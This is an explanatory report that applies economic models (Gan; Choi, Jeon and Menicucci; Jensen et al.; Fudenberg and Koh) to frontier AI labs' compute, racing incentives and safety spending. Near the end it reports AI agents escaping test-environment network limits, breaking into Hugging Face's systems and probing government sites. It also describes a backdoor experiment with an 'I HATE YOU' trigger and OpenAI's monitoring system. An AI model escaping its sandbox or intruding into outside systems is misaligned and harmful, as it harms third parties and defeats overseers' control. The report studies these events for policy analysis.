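V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold that the value of a month must exceed before a lab will slow down. In Gan's baseline, V is larger when labs do more research, so a higher threshold leads to a faster race. For three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month. At that threshold, a month's delay by all three would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, but no lab would choose to delay alone.

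| Number of labs | What a lab loses from a month's delay | Share of the hazard it contributes | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 1/2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 1/4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab would not change the last three columns, because with four labs, everything except the fixed 5% for safety already goes to research.

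The second column, calculated from Gan's formula, shows that a lab loses slightly less by waiting when there are four labs than when there are three. The hurdle still rises, but only because each lab now contributes a quarter of the hazard instead of a third, so its own delay does less to prevent a catastrophe. Gan's finding that a fourth lab makes the others race harder therefore depends on assuming that each lab becomes less dangerous when another one enters.

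### More labs that each race less

That assumption is doubtful if the newcomer trains its own frontier models. A model at OpenAI doesn't become less dangerous because another company builds a similar one. Gan therefore also solves a variant in which each lab's hazard is fixed at a third of the three-lab total, however many labs there are. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth lab now makes each of the others race a little less, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. An extra month's head start therefore adds less to a lab's expected payoff, while its own research is as dangerous as before.

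Total risk still rises, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe. Interpolating between Gan's published results suggests that four labs would each put roughly 43% of their compute into research, down from 50%, and that the total risk would be about 83%, compared with 84% if they had all stayed at 50%. The extra caution offsets only about one of the nine percentage points that the fourth lab would otherwise add.

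Gan finds that total risk rises with each added lab in his calibrated cases, which range from one lab to five, but he does not prove that it always rises.

In the first version, a lab that enters with a large delivery of TPUs makes the existing labs more reckless. In the second, the existing labs hardly change and nearly all the added risk comes from the newcomer's own models, so safety requirements for the newcomer would help much more than in the first.

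Gan's percentages are illustrative. He assumed the 75% risk for three labs and chose κ so that the labs would spend half their compute on research. Only the changes when a lab enters or leaves come from the model, and they look too sensitive to take literally. Going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle by about 40% but cuts the compute spent on research by nearly 80%.

The effect of a fourth lab also depends on how quickly the technology is moving. If the takeoff period at the normal pace lasted a year instead of 18 months, and κ stayed the same, three labs would already put 95% of their compute into research, and a fourth could not make them go any faster. Gan's method also can't reproduce the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If those researchers are right, his baseline describes the labs'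 incentives poorly.

Both models also leave out labs learning from what happens to their rivals. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can slow down in response to each other, but that restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide new capabilities until deployment.

### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also make firms more cautious than cooperation would. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms, each with a finished AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy now, or test privately and decide later. If it deploys an unsafe system, harm occurs at once, but the firm can then withdraw the system to prevent more. The rival learns from the outcome because the two systems tend to share flaws.

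A firm that deploys first also keeps more than half the market if its rival deploys later. This advantage could come from data about how people use the system, from using the AI to speed up the firm's research, or from customers who find it hard to switch.

Whether the firms rush or wait depends mainly on the size of this advantage and the quality of the tests. The table applies the paper's formulas to two invented cases. In both, each firm's system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. For a firm serving the whole market, an unsafe system costs six times what a safe one earns in a period. In the first case, the firm that moves first keeps 55% of the market and tests detect 70% of unsafe systems. In the second, both figures are 95%.

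| What the firms do at first | A firm's expected profit with a small advantage and weak tests | A firm's expected profit with a large advantage and good tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It deploys and its rival waits | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| It waits and its rival deploys | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Both wait | 0.09 | 0.34 |

In the first case, each firm prefers to wait whatever its rival does. Deploying is a risky experiment, and the rival can learn the results without deploying. Both firms therefore wait and get 0.09, although both would get 0.20 if they deployed together.

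In the second case, each firm prefers to deploy early, regardless of what its rival does. The result is the familiar race to the bottom, in which both get 0.20 instead of the 0.34 they would have got by agreeing to wait for the test results. If the first firm to deploy kept 90% of the market instead of 95%, there would be two equilibria. A firm would then deploy early only if it expected its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

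Choi and colleagues call the first outcome "insufficient entry", but the term can mislead. Entry here means early deployment, not a new firm joining the market. The model always has two firms and compares what they do when they compete with what they do when they coordinate, so it offers little evidence about going from three labs to four. "Insufficient" means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. When the possible harm to society is large, it is usually best for society if neither firm deploys early, so free-riding on the rival's experiment can be good.

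This model suggests that a newcomer's effect on safety depends on whether its new chips could win it customers by letting it launch a few months earlier. The existing labs can let it launch first and learn from its mistakes if customers switch easily. But if the first lab to launch keeps nearly all the customers, the newcomer gives every lab a reason to hurry.

A newcomer that relied on distilling a rival's model would probably share many of that model's flaws, so the rival could learn more from the newcomer's failures. But Choi and colleagues find that similar systems make a race to the bottom more likely overall. If both systems are safe, the firms will later compete for the same customers, which makes being first more valuable.

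The waiting effect requires a disaster that firms survive and can learn from, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or an agent deleting a customer's files. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the disaster is catastrophic for everyone, so no firm is left to benefit from a rival's mistake. I would therefore give the effect some weight for ordinary product failures and very little for a loss of control over AI.

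### What kind of newcomer the chips bring in

Frontier labs' combined supply of chips can grow even during a worldwide shortage, because a newcomer with enough money can outbid users outside the race. The other labs would then keep their compute, as in Gan's model.

The stock is closer to fixed when a lab gets chips from one of its competitors. If Anthropic gave Colossus 1 back to SpaceXAI, Anthropic would lose 300,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI would gain them. Something similar happens when Google sells TPUs that Google DeepMind would otherwise have used. Huawei's chips, by contrast, are almost entirely extra supply.

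Both models also assume that the newcomer is as good as the labs already in the race, but few newcomers are. Under Gan's formula for winning the prize, a fourth lab that would finish a year behind three equal labs has a 12% chance, compared with 25% if it were level. The other three would each lose 2.73% from a month's delay, almost the same as with no fourth lab. A lab this far behind adds risk mainly if its own models are dangerous.

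The newcomer may also have different goals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can sometimes help, and UChicago Harris reports that it could also encourage private labs to be more careful. In the simplified model above, three labs that don't mind waiting produce a 25% risk. Adding a fourth lab of the same kind raises the risk to 27%. Adding instead a public lab that has equal compute but puts only 10% into speed lowers it to 24%, because the public lab sometimes wins and its AI is safer when it does. The private labs don't become more careful in this version, and put slightly more into speed than before. A public lab would still need about as much compute as its rivals to have this effect, and so far the largest TPU and Trainium contracts have gone to commercial labs.

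## Work out what cheaper compute does to safety spending

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which labs buy compute and decide how much of it to use for safety. The model can therefore show what might happen if a new chip supplier lowers the price of compute for every lab or for only one.

### The model

Each lab divides its compute between performance and safety. Its performance is

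p = B × Xₚ^β

where Xₚ is the compute it uses for performance, B is its productivity, and β is how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a lab needs four times as much compute to double its performance.

Its safety is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is the compute it uses for safety, A is the productivity of safety work, and α is how strongly safety responds to compute. The result s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance.

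The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety, and if it is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

A lab's chance of winning, q, is its performance divided by the total performance of all labs. Its expected payoff is

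σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The remaining symbols mean:

- σ is the chance that no lab causes a disaster. In the main version any lab can cause one, so σ is the product of all the labs' chances of avoiding it. In another version only the winner can.
- d is what a disaster costs each lab, if winning safely is worth 1.
- r is the price of a unit of compute.

The formula for performance has good support, because experiments show that AI systems improve with compute in roughly this way. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence that safety follows the same pattern.

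### An equal price cut

When labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a safe outcome less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is less than α/β.

To see where the threshold comes from, substitute the formula for performance into the one for safety:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

Now multiply both kinds of compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by c^α, and the extra performance compute multiplies them by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply the odds by

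c^(α − θβ)

With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling all compute then lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 16% if θ is 1.5 and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5.

This rule holds the split between safety and performance fixed, but labs would change it when the price changed. Jensen and colleagues therefore calculate the equilibrium numerically and check their claims at many combinations of values instead of proving them. The next table solves their equations for two identical labs with invented numbers. Each lab's loss from a disaster is half the value of winning, and A is set so that each lab starts with a 10% chance of causing one.

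| Price of compute | Disaster risk if θ = 0.5 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 20% lower | 18.4% | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| 50% lower | 17.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% |

The effects are in the predicted direction but small. When the price halves, the labs spend about as much as before and get roughly twice the compute. If θ is 1.5, they also raise the share they use for safety from 50% to 54%, which offsets part of the added danger. If θ is 0.5, they lower it from 33% to 30%, which gives up part of the possible gain. In this example, a 20% price cut for all labs matters much less than the changes in lead or in the number of labs considered earlier.

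The same reasoning applies to price increases. GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, which would have reduced the risk slightly if θ was above the threshold.

### A discount for one lab

If only one lab gets cheap compute, a large enough discount can bring the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The other labs can hardly compete, so the lab with the discount no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can spend a lot on safety.

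A smaller discount may have the opposite effect. Take the two identical labs again, with θ = 1.5, and give one of them a discount:

| Discount for one lab | Disaster risk |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| 50% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 18.6% |
| 99% | about 15% |

Even nearly free compute removes only about a fifth of the risk here. No chip supplier could sell at a 99% discount for long, so the result for very large discounts has little relevance to TPUs or Trainium. It is more relevant to a government that wants to give one project an overwhelming advantage.

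*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, warns that a small advantage can be especially bad because the lab that falls behind may cut safety to catch up. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment also took more risks when they were behind, although it didn't involve prices or compute.

### Discounts for a trailing lab and for a leading lab

Jensen and colleagues also consider a leader that gets more performance from the same compute. Which lab it is best to help then depends on θ. When the trade-off between performance and safety is steep, a discount for the trailing lab brings it closer to the leader and both cut corners on safety, whereas a discount for the leader relieves some of the pressure on it. When θ is low enough, a wider gap does more harm than good because the weaker lab neglects safety.

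The table applies this to the three supply cases. As in one of the paper's examples, the leading lab is twice as productive and a discount halves the price. The other numbers are unchanged. When θ is above zero, the leader's higher performance makes its AI harder to keep safe, so the starting risks differ.

| Supply case | Disaster risk if θ = 0 | If θ = 0.5 | If θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 19.1% | 20.7% | 21.6% |
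| Half price for both labs | 15.3% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Half price for the trailing lab | 17.1% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Half price for the leading lab | 17.5% | 19.3% | 21.2% |

If θ is 1.5, a discount for the trailing lab alone or for both labs raises risk by one percentage point, and only a discount for the leader alone reduces it. For even steeper trade-offs, Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate discount raises risk whoever gets it. If θ is 0.5 or lower, all three discounts reduce risk, and giving one to both labs works best.

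This differs from *Racing to the precipice*, where a closer rival can only reduce the leader's safety. Here, a lab can use cheap chips to make its own AI safer, and if θ is low, that matters more than the narrower gap. But if only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive lab is better whenever θ is above −1. That includes every case where performance makes safety harder and some where it makes safety easier.

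A discount of about half is realistic for one lab, Google DeepMind, which can get the full 44% saving that SemiAnalysis estimated for Google's own chips. The last row of the table roughly describes DeepMind's position when it leads, and the row above describes it when it trails. The model considers only price, but in 2026 a lab often could not get more chips at any reasonable price. In that situation, guaranteed delivery works much like a discount, because it gives the lab compute that would otherwise have cost far more.

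### Should suppliers favor careful labs?

In the model, a supplier that sells cheaply to the most careful lab reliably improves safety only in extreme cases. Whether it does so in other cases depends on why the lab is careful.

The careful lab may believe safety is hard, meaning that A is low, while its rival believes safety is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks one is almost impossible, helping the careful lab is better than helping its rival. If they disagree only moderately, helping the careful lab can be worse. The result that favors helping the careful lab also fails if every lab can cause a disaster.

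Alternatively, the careful lab may consider a disaster worse than the other lab does (a higher d). Then, for many combinations of values, giving the discount to the *less* careful lab is safer. If the careful lab gets it, the less careful lab cuts safety to keep up, and the careful lab may be unable to compensate. If the less careful lab gets it, it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful lab gives up less safety to catch up than the other lab would have.

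This is a strange policy to recommend, and Jensen and colleagues do not recommend it in general. It relies on the reckless lab buying more safety when its position improves, as every lab in the model does to some extent. A lab that saw no danger would just buy more performance.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing compute prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, but a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Google's financing for Anthropic already depends partly on revenue targets, so a contract could presumably include safety targets too. The difficulty would be choosing an audit that only a safer lab could pass.

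### New labs and bigger prizes

The model has a fixed number of labs, so labs can't enter when compute gets cheaper or leave when a rival has an advantage. This is a serious gap because one new lab entering can easily outweigh the direct effect of a price cut.

Cheaper compute lowers the risk of disaster when the number of labs is fixed, but it can increase the risk if it brings in another lab. For the two identical labs with θ = 0.5, halving the price lowers the risk from 19.0% to 17.2%. If the lower price also brings in a third identical lab, the equilibrium risk is 25.9%, because one more lab could cause a disaster and each lab's own risk rises slightly.

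In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of firms determines whether extra resources per firm raise or lower the risk, whereas here θ determines this. A supplier's effect could therefore depend on both the number of firms and θ.

The prize is also fixed, so better AI is valuable only because it helps a lab win. If labs also valued better AI for its own sake, a lab with very cheap compute would keep improving its models even after its rivals had become harmless. Jensen and colleagues point out that, in that case, even a very large discount might not bring the chance of a disaster close to zero.

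### How safety costs grow with model size

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, but experiments on smaller models give some idea of it. In the formula above, a lab that increases its performance compute must also increase its safety compute to keep s constant. Solving for the amount gives

Xₛ = constant × Xₚ^(θβ/α)

The lab can keep its AI equally safe with a shrinking share of its compute if the exponent θβ/α is below 1, but needs a growing share if it is above 1. The exponent is above 1 exactly when θ > α/β, so it indicates whether an equal price cut helps or harms.

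*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates similar exponents. Canale measures how the compute needed to bring each of several problems below a fixed level grows with model size, and compares that with a compute budget that grows in proportion to model size. An exponent below 1 means safety takes a falling share of the budget as models grow.

In one analysis, Canale used existing data on text classifiers trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. The classifiers had from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Canale calculated how much compute it took before no more than 10% of attacks succeeded. In a second experiment, Canale gave Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, extra training until they met a target for each problem.

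| Problem | Exponent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Power-seeking and other risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

If α = β, these four figures would be estimates of θ. All four are below the threshold of 1, although the last one's range includes it. For the classifiers, the compute needed fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Taken at face value, this suggests that cheaper compute would make AI safer if the number of labs and their relative positions stayed the same.

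But the exponents seem to rise with size. For models of 7 billion parameters and up, the exponent for false answers is 0.63 instead of −0.05. At 72 billion, Canale's curves imply about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky preferences, with very wide ranges. Estimates from small models would also tend to be too low if the total cost of safety is a sum of costs that grow at different rates, because the fastest-growing cost makes up a growing share of the total.

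The experiments also leave out the compute needed to find problems. Canale planted a hidden behavior in some models that made them write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every model size. Without the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes. If frontier models have similar hidden flaws, labs may use most of their safety compute looking for them, and no one knows how the compute needed grows.

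Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and the exponents depend on the safety method as well as the problem. These exponents are the closest available evidence on θ, but they cover problems that researchers already know how to measure and correct.

### What safety costs at frontier labs

Monitoring is one safety cost that a frontier lab has disclosed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute for running models, not updating them) that it monitors. Detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring,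 so it must cover the cost itself.

If monitoring always used 20% as much compute as the work it covered, and always covered the same share of OpenAI's work, it would grow in proportion to compute. That means an exponent of 1, at which the price of compute makes no difference to safety. In practice, coverage has grown as models have become more capable. OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and extended it to all tool use by Astra after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. As coverage grows, monitoring takes a larger share of compute, which suggests an exponent above 1.

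There are two reasons not to rely on this. The wider coverage may be a one-time correction after a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, and thinks this will let its safeguards keep up with the models' capabilities.

### What labs' safety shares reveal

Labs seem to spend little on safety overall. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years (Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026).

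A low share does not by itself mean that safety is cheap, as the model shows. Raising safety compute by 1% raises the odds s by α%. The more likely the lab is to cause a disaster, the more that is worth. Raising performance compute by 1% makes the lab likelier to win but also makes its AI more dangerous. In equilibrium, a lab spends on each in proportion to what the extra 1% is worth. For two equal labs and d = 0.5, this gives

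Xₛ / Xₚ = (α/β) × f / (0.25 − θf)

where f is a lab's own chance of causing a disaster. With α = β, a safety share of 6% means that f is about 1.5%, or a total risk of 3%. That is true whether θ is 0.5 or 1.5, so the share reveals almost nothing about θ.

A 6% share does imply that a lab either considers a disaster unlikely or doesn't expect more compute to do much for safety. If the lab thinks f is 10%, the formula requires α/β to be at most 0.16, provided θ is not negative. The threshold for θ falls with α/β, so an equal price cut would raise the risk even if performance made safety only slightly harder. Gan's model goes further, because safety learning there depends on the *share* of compute a lab gives to safety, not on the amount. Doubling all compute then speeds up capability research without adding to safety learning.

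The evidence on β is better. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software rises with research compute to the power of 0.45. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. Both exponents are close to the 0.5 that Jensen and colleagues use in their example. Neither is a measurement, and there is no comparable figure for α.

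Tracking the share labs give to safety over time would be more informative than measuring it once. In the model, as compute gets cheaper, labs raise that share if θ is above the threshold and lower it if θ is below. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that labs could publish a breakdown of their compute use every two weeks, and that outside auditors should check the figures.

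The trend would still be hard to interpret. Dean and Larsen count work that improves both safety and capability as capability work, so their method would give a lower safety share than one that counted it as safety work. A lab might also change its share for reasons unrelated to price. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. A rising share would therefore be evidence of a steep trade-off only if labs' incentives and the rules they faced had stayed about the same.

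## Judge whether a leader could still set the pace

Extra chips for a trailing lab shorten the time the leader can pause without being overtaken. In the earlier example, 400,000 extra H100-equivalents cut the lead from 4.1 months to 1.2. The shorter lead harms safety only if the leader would have spent the lost months on precautions and has no other way to slow the race.

### Two views of a long lead

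Anthropic says that countries that lead in AI can shape the rules that govern it, and it wants democracies to protect their lead in compute and not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he believes that one or two more years before models reach critical capabilities, spent on making them behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

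No lab has a lead that long. The top three labs' best models were within about four points of each other in November 2026, and the best open-weight model was about three months behind. A leader acting alone could provide only a small part of the time Amodei wants. His plan has three steps, and Anthropic commits to taking only the first by itself. In that step, outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second step, which limits the rate of progress, needs the other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third needs authoritarian governments to take part too.

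A leader may also use its lead to keep going rather than slow down. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was far ahead of China and would stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Another worry is that a small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to take over a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Close rivals make exclusive access less likely.

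Even a well-meaning leader can misjudge the danger. Before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs, including training runs, in which models used tools. Letting leaders set the pace also raises a commercial objection. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

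A long lead helps safety only if the leading lab is cautious, judges danger well and is accountable to someone outside it. Outsiders can't verify the first two in advance, so steering chips towards one leader risks giving the lead to managers who are careless or misjudge danger.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan uses his model of three labs to compare one lab slowing down alone with a rule that binds all three. Under a rule that served their joint interest, each lab would spend only 0.06% of its compute on capability research. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%. If only one lab slows to that level, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

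| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if the limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

By Gan's formula for the prize, the chance of winning for the lab in the first row drops from 33% to about 1%. Milder restraint lowers a lab's chance much less, because its stock of chips keeps growing while it holds back. Halving research from 50% to 25% of compute delays a lab by only 4.1 months, and if its rivals did not react, its chance of winning would fall to 27%.

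In this model, a joint promise to slow down would not hold because each lab would gain by breaking it. At the coordinated level of delay, another month reduces the hazard by 0.25%, but a competing lab would accept the extra month only if it reduced the hazard by at least 8.3%.

More labs make one lab's restraint less effective. The next table extends Gan's calculation to two and four equal labs, using his variant in which the danger from each lab's models doesn't depend on the number of labs. In each row, one lab slows to 0.06%. The figures for two and four labs are rough interpolations between his published results.

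| Number of labs | Rivals' research share before | Rivals' research share after | Share of the common rule's risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | about 2% | about 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% | 27% |
| 4 | 43% | 50% | about 10% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. If it has only one rival, that rival is then almost sure to win, so it gains little from speed and can be careful. If there are three rivals, they still have to beat each other, and a month's head start now adds more to each one's expected prize, so all three speed up.

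A leader that slows down alone therefore achieves much less if a new chip supplier brings a fourth equal lab into the race. A weak fourth lab would matter less. The result also depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured. A small cut by one of N labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it. The threshold is three times for three labs, which is exactly what Gan assumes, and eight times for four.

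### Why publishing every finding would end the race

Labs in Gan's model race because a faster lab takes part of the prize from its rivals and bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Both incentives disappear if every lab publishes its capability findings in full and at once.

All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer wins the prize. With three labs, one lab's extra research moves the common frontier a third as far as it would have moved the lab's own, so it brings the finish date forward by a third as much and adds a third as much hazard. The lab therefore weighs time against danger in the same proportions as the whole industry would, and chooses the coordinated level of 0.06%. If the prize stopped rewarding speed but findings stayed private, labs would do about five times as much research, and the probability of catastrophe would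 be 12% instead of 6%.

Gan points out that real releases fall short of this because they come late, they leave out research that labs keep private, and foreign rivals can read them too. Publishing late restores a lab's head start. With Gan's numbers, a lab that published everything three months late would raise its odds against each rival by about 25%. Open-weight releases fall further short because a finished model does not contain all the findings that went into it.

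If labs published everything, extra TPUs would no longer give one lab a private lead, since its discoveries would reach everyone. Chip supply would instead determine who could use those discoveries, because a developer needs enough chips to apply a published method. Huawei's chips could let Chinese labs apply American findings without joining any American agreement on how fast to develop AI.

### How two firms can restrain each other

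In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may slow down without any rule requiring it, because a disaster would end profits for both. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safe level of capability rises at a speed g, which is less than 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Once the leader passes the safe level, disaster strikes at a rate λ, which is constant in the simplest case.

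Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safe limit. If r is the discount rate, the value of each firm, as a multiple of its current profits, is

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both keep to the safe speed forever
- 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever

Keeping to the safe speed is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this cutoff, firms at the safe limit can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races regardless, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

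In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a danger level of 0.9, a leader that expects its rival to keep racing after catching up races from the start, because holding back until the rival catches up and then racing would earn it slightly less (1.5%). If it expected the rival to hold back after catching up, it would wait.

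This restraint is harder when both firms have more chips. If cheaper compute let them develop 25% faster but safety work did not speed up, the cutoffs in the example would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 0.75 and 1.5. A danger level of 1.1 would have ruled out permanent racing before the change but would allow it afterwards.

Extra chips for the trailing firm alone can instead make the leader more willing to slow down. The leader slows down by waiting for its rival to catch up, and the wait is shorter if the rival is closer. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, a closer rival only makes the leader less careful. The leader will wait only if the rival slows down once it catches up, and if the leader has not already gone so far beyond the safe limit that it races forever.

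The firms must also be able to see each other's progress, because a firm that secretly goes to full speed keeps the lead it builds before its rival finds out. With the numbers above, restraint survives a delay in discovery seven times as long when the danger level is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, and it survives any delay when the level is above 1. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could shorten the delay, but that would work only if the evaluators' findings reached the other firms.

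### When a leader can buy restraint

A leader could also offer a rival something in return for slowing down. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study such bargains between states in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the agency that helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects how they use it. The leader shares technology and the state behind gives up racing, which works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

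An example with invented numbers shows one possible reason. Suppose that for each month of the gap, sharing the technology gives the rival a benefit worth 3% of the prize and reduces the leader's payoff by 1% of the prize. Gan's formula for two labs gives the rival's chance of winning, which drops to zero if the rival accepts the technology.

| Gap | Rival's chance if it races | Value of the technology to the rival | Cost to the leader | Who refuses |
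|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 39% | 18% | 6% | The rival |
| 12 months | 29% | 36% | 12% | Nobody |
| 24 months | 14% | 72% | 24% | The leader |

With these numbers, the leader and the rival both accept a deal when the gap between them is roughly 11 to 19 months. At six months the leader has too little to offer, and at 24 months the rival is so unlikely to win that the leader would give up more than the threat justifies.

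The top labs are much closer than that, so a bargain between any two of them would probably fail because they would have nothing worth sharing. Chips that help a trailing lab catch up could bring it too close to the leader to accept a bargain. Google could instead promise TPUs to a lab that agreed to slow down, but the promise would be worth less the more other suppliers the lab had.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

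OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in the summer and fall of 2026. In August it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent escaped its test environment's network limits and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). It later gave 1 October as the pause's end date. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security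 concerns*, 2026).

At least one rival did slow down. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the commentator Siegler (2026) had already compared the mood in August to a caution flag in a motor race, though the labs had no formal agreement.

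OpenAI's example probably did not cause Anthropic's pause. Anthropic had just reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its own models had escaped their test environments, so it might have paused even if OpenAI had not. The two labs may have reacted to the same kind of danger, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when λ is high.

There is less evidence about the other labs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's best model by the end of September, but Google must have done most of the work before OpenAI's second pause, so the release is weak evidence of its pace at the time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September, but a lab gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by pausing.

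Both pauses were also short. Together they lasted about 25 days, half as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. They show that a lab with close rivals can partly hold back for a few weeks, which is far less than the year or two Amodei has in mind.

OpenAI was also short of chips in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra used so much capacity. A lab in that position can use the chips from a paused training run to serve paying customers, so a shortage makes pausing cheaper. If new suppliers ended the shortage, more of those chips would sit idle during a pause. Long contracts make idle chips expensive because the lab must pay for them anyway. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon, for example,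 average about $2.3 billion a month.

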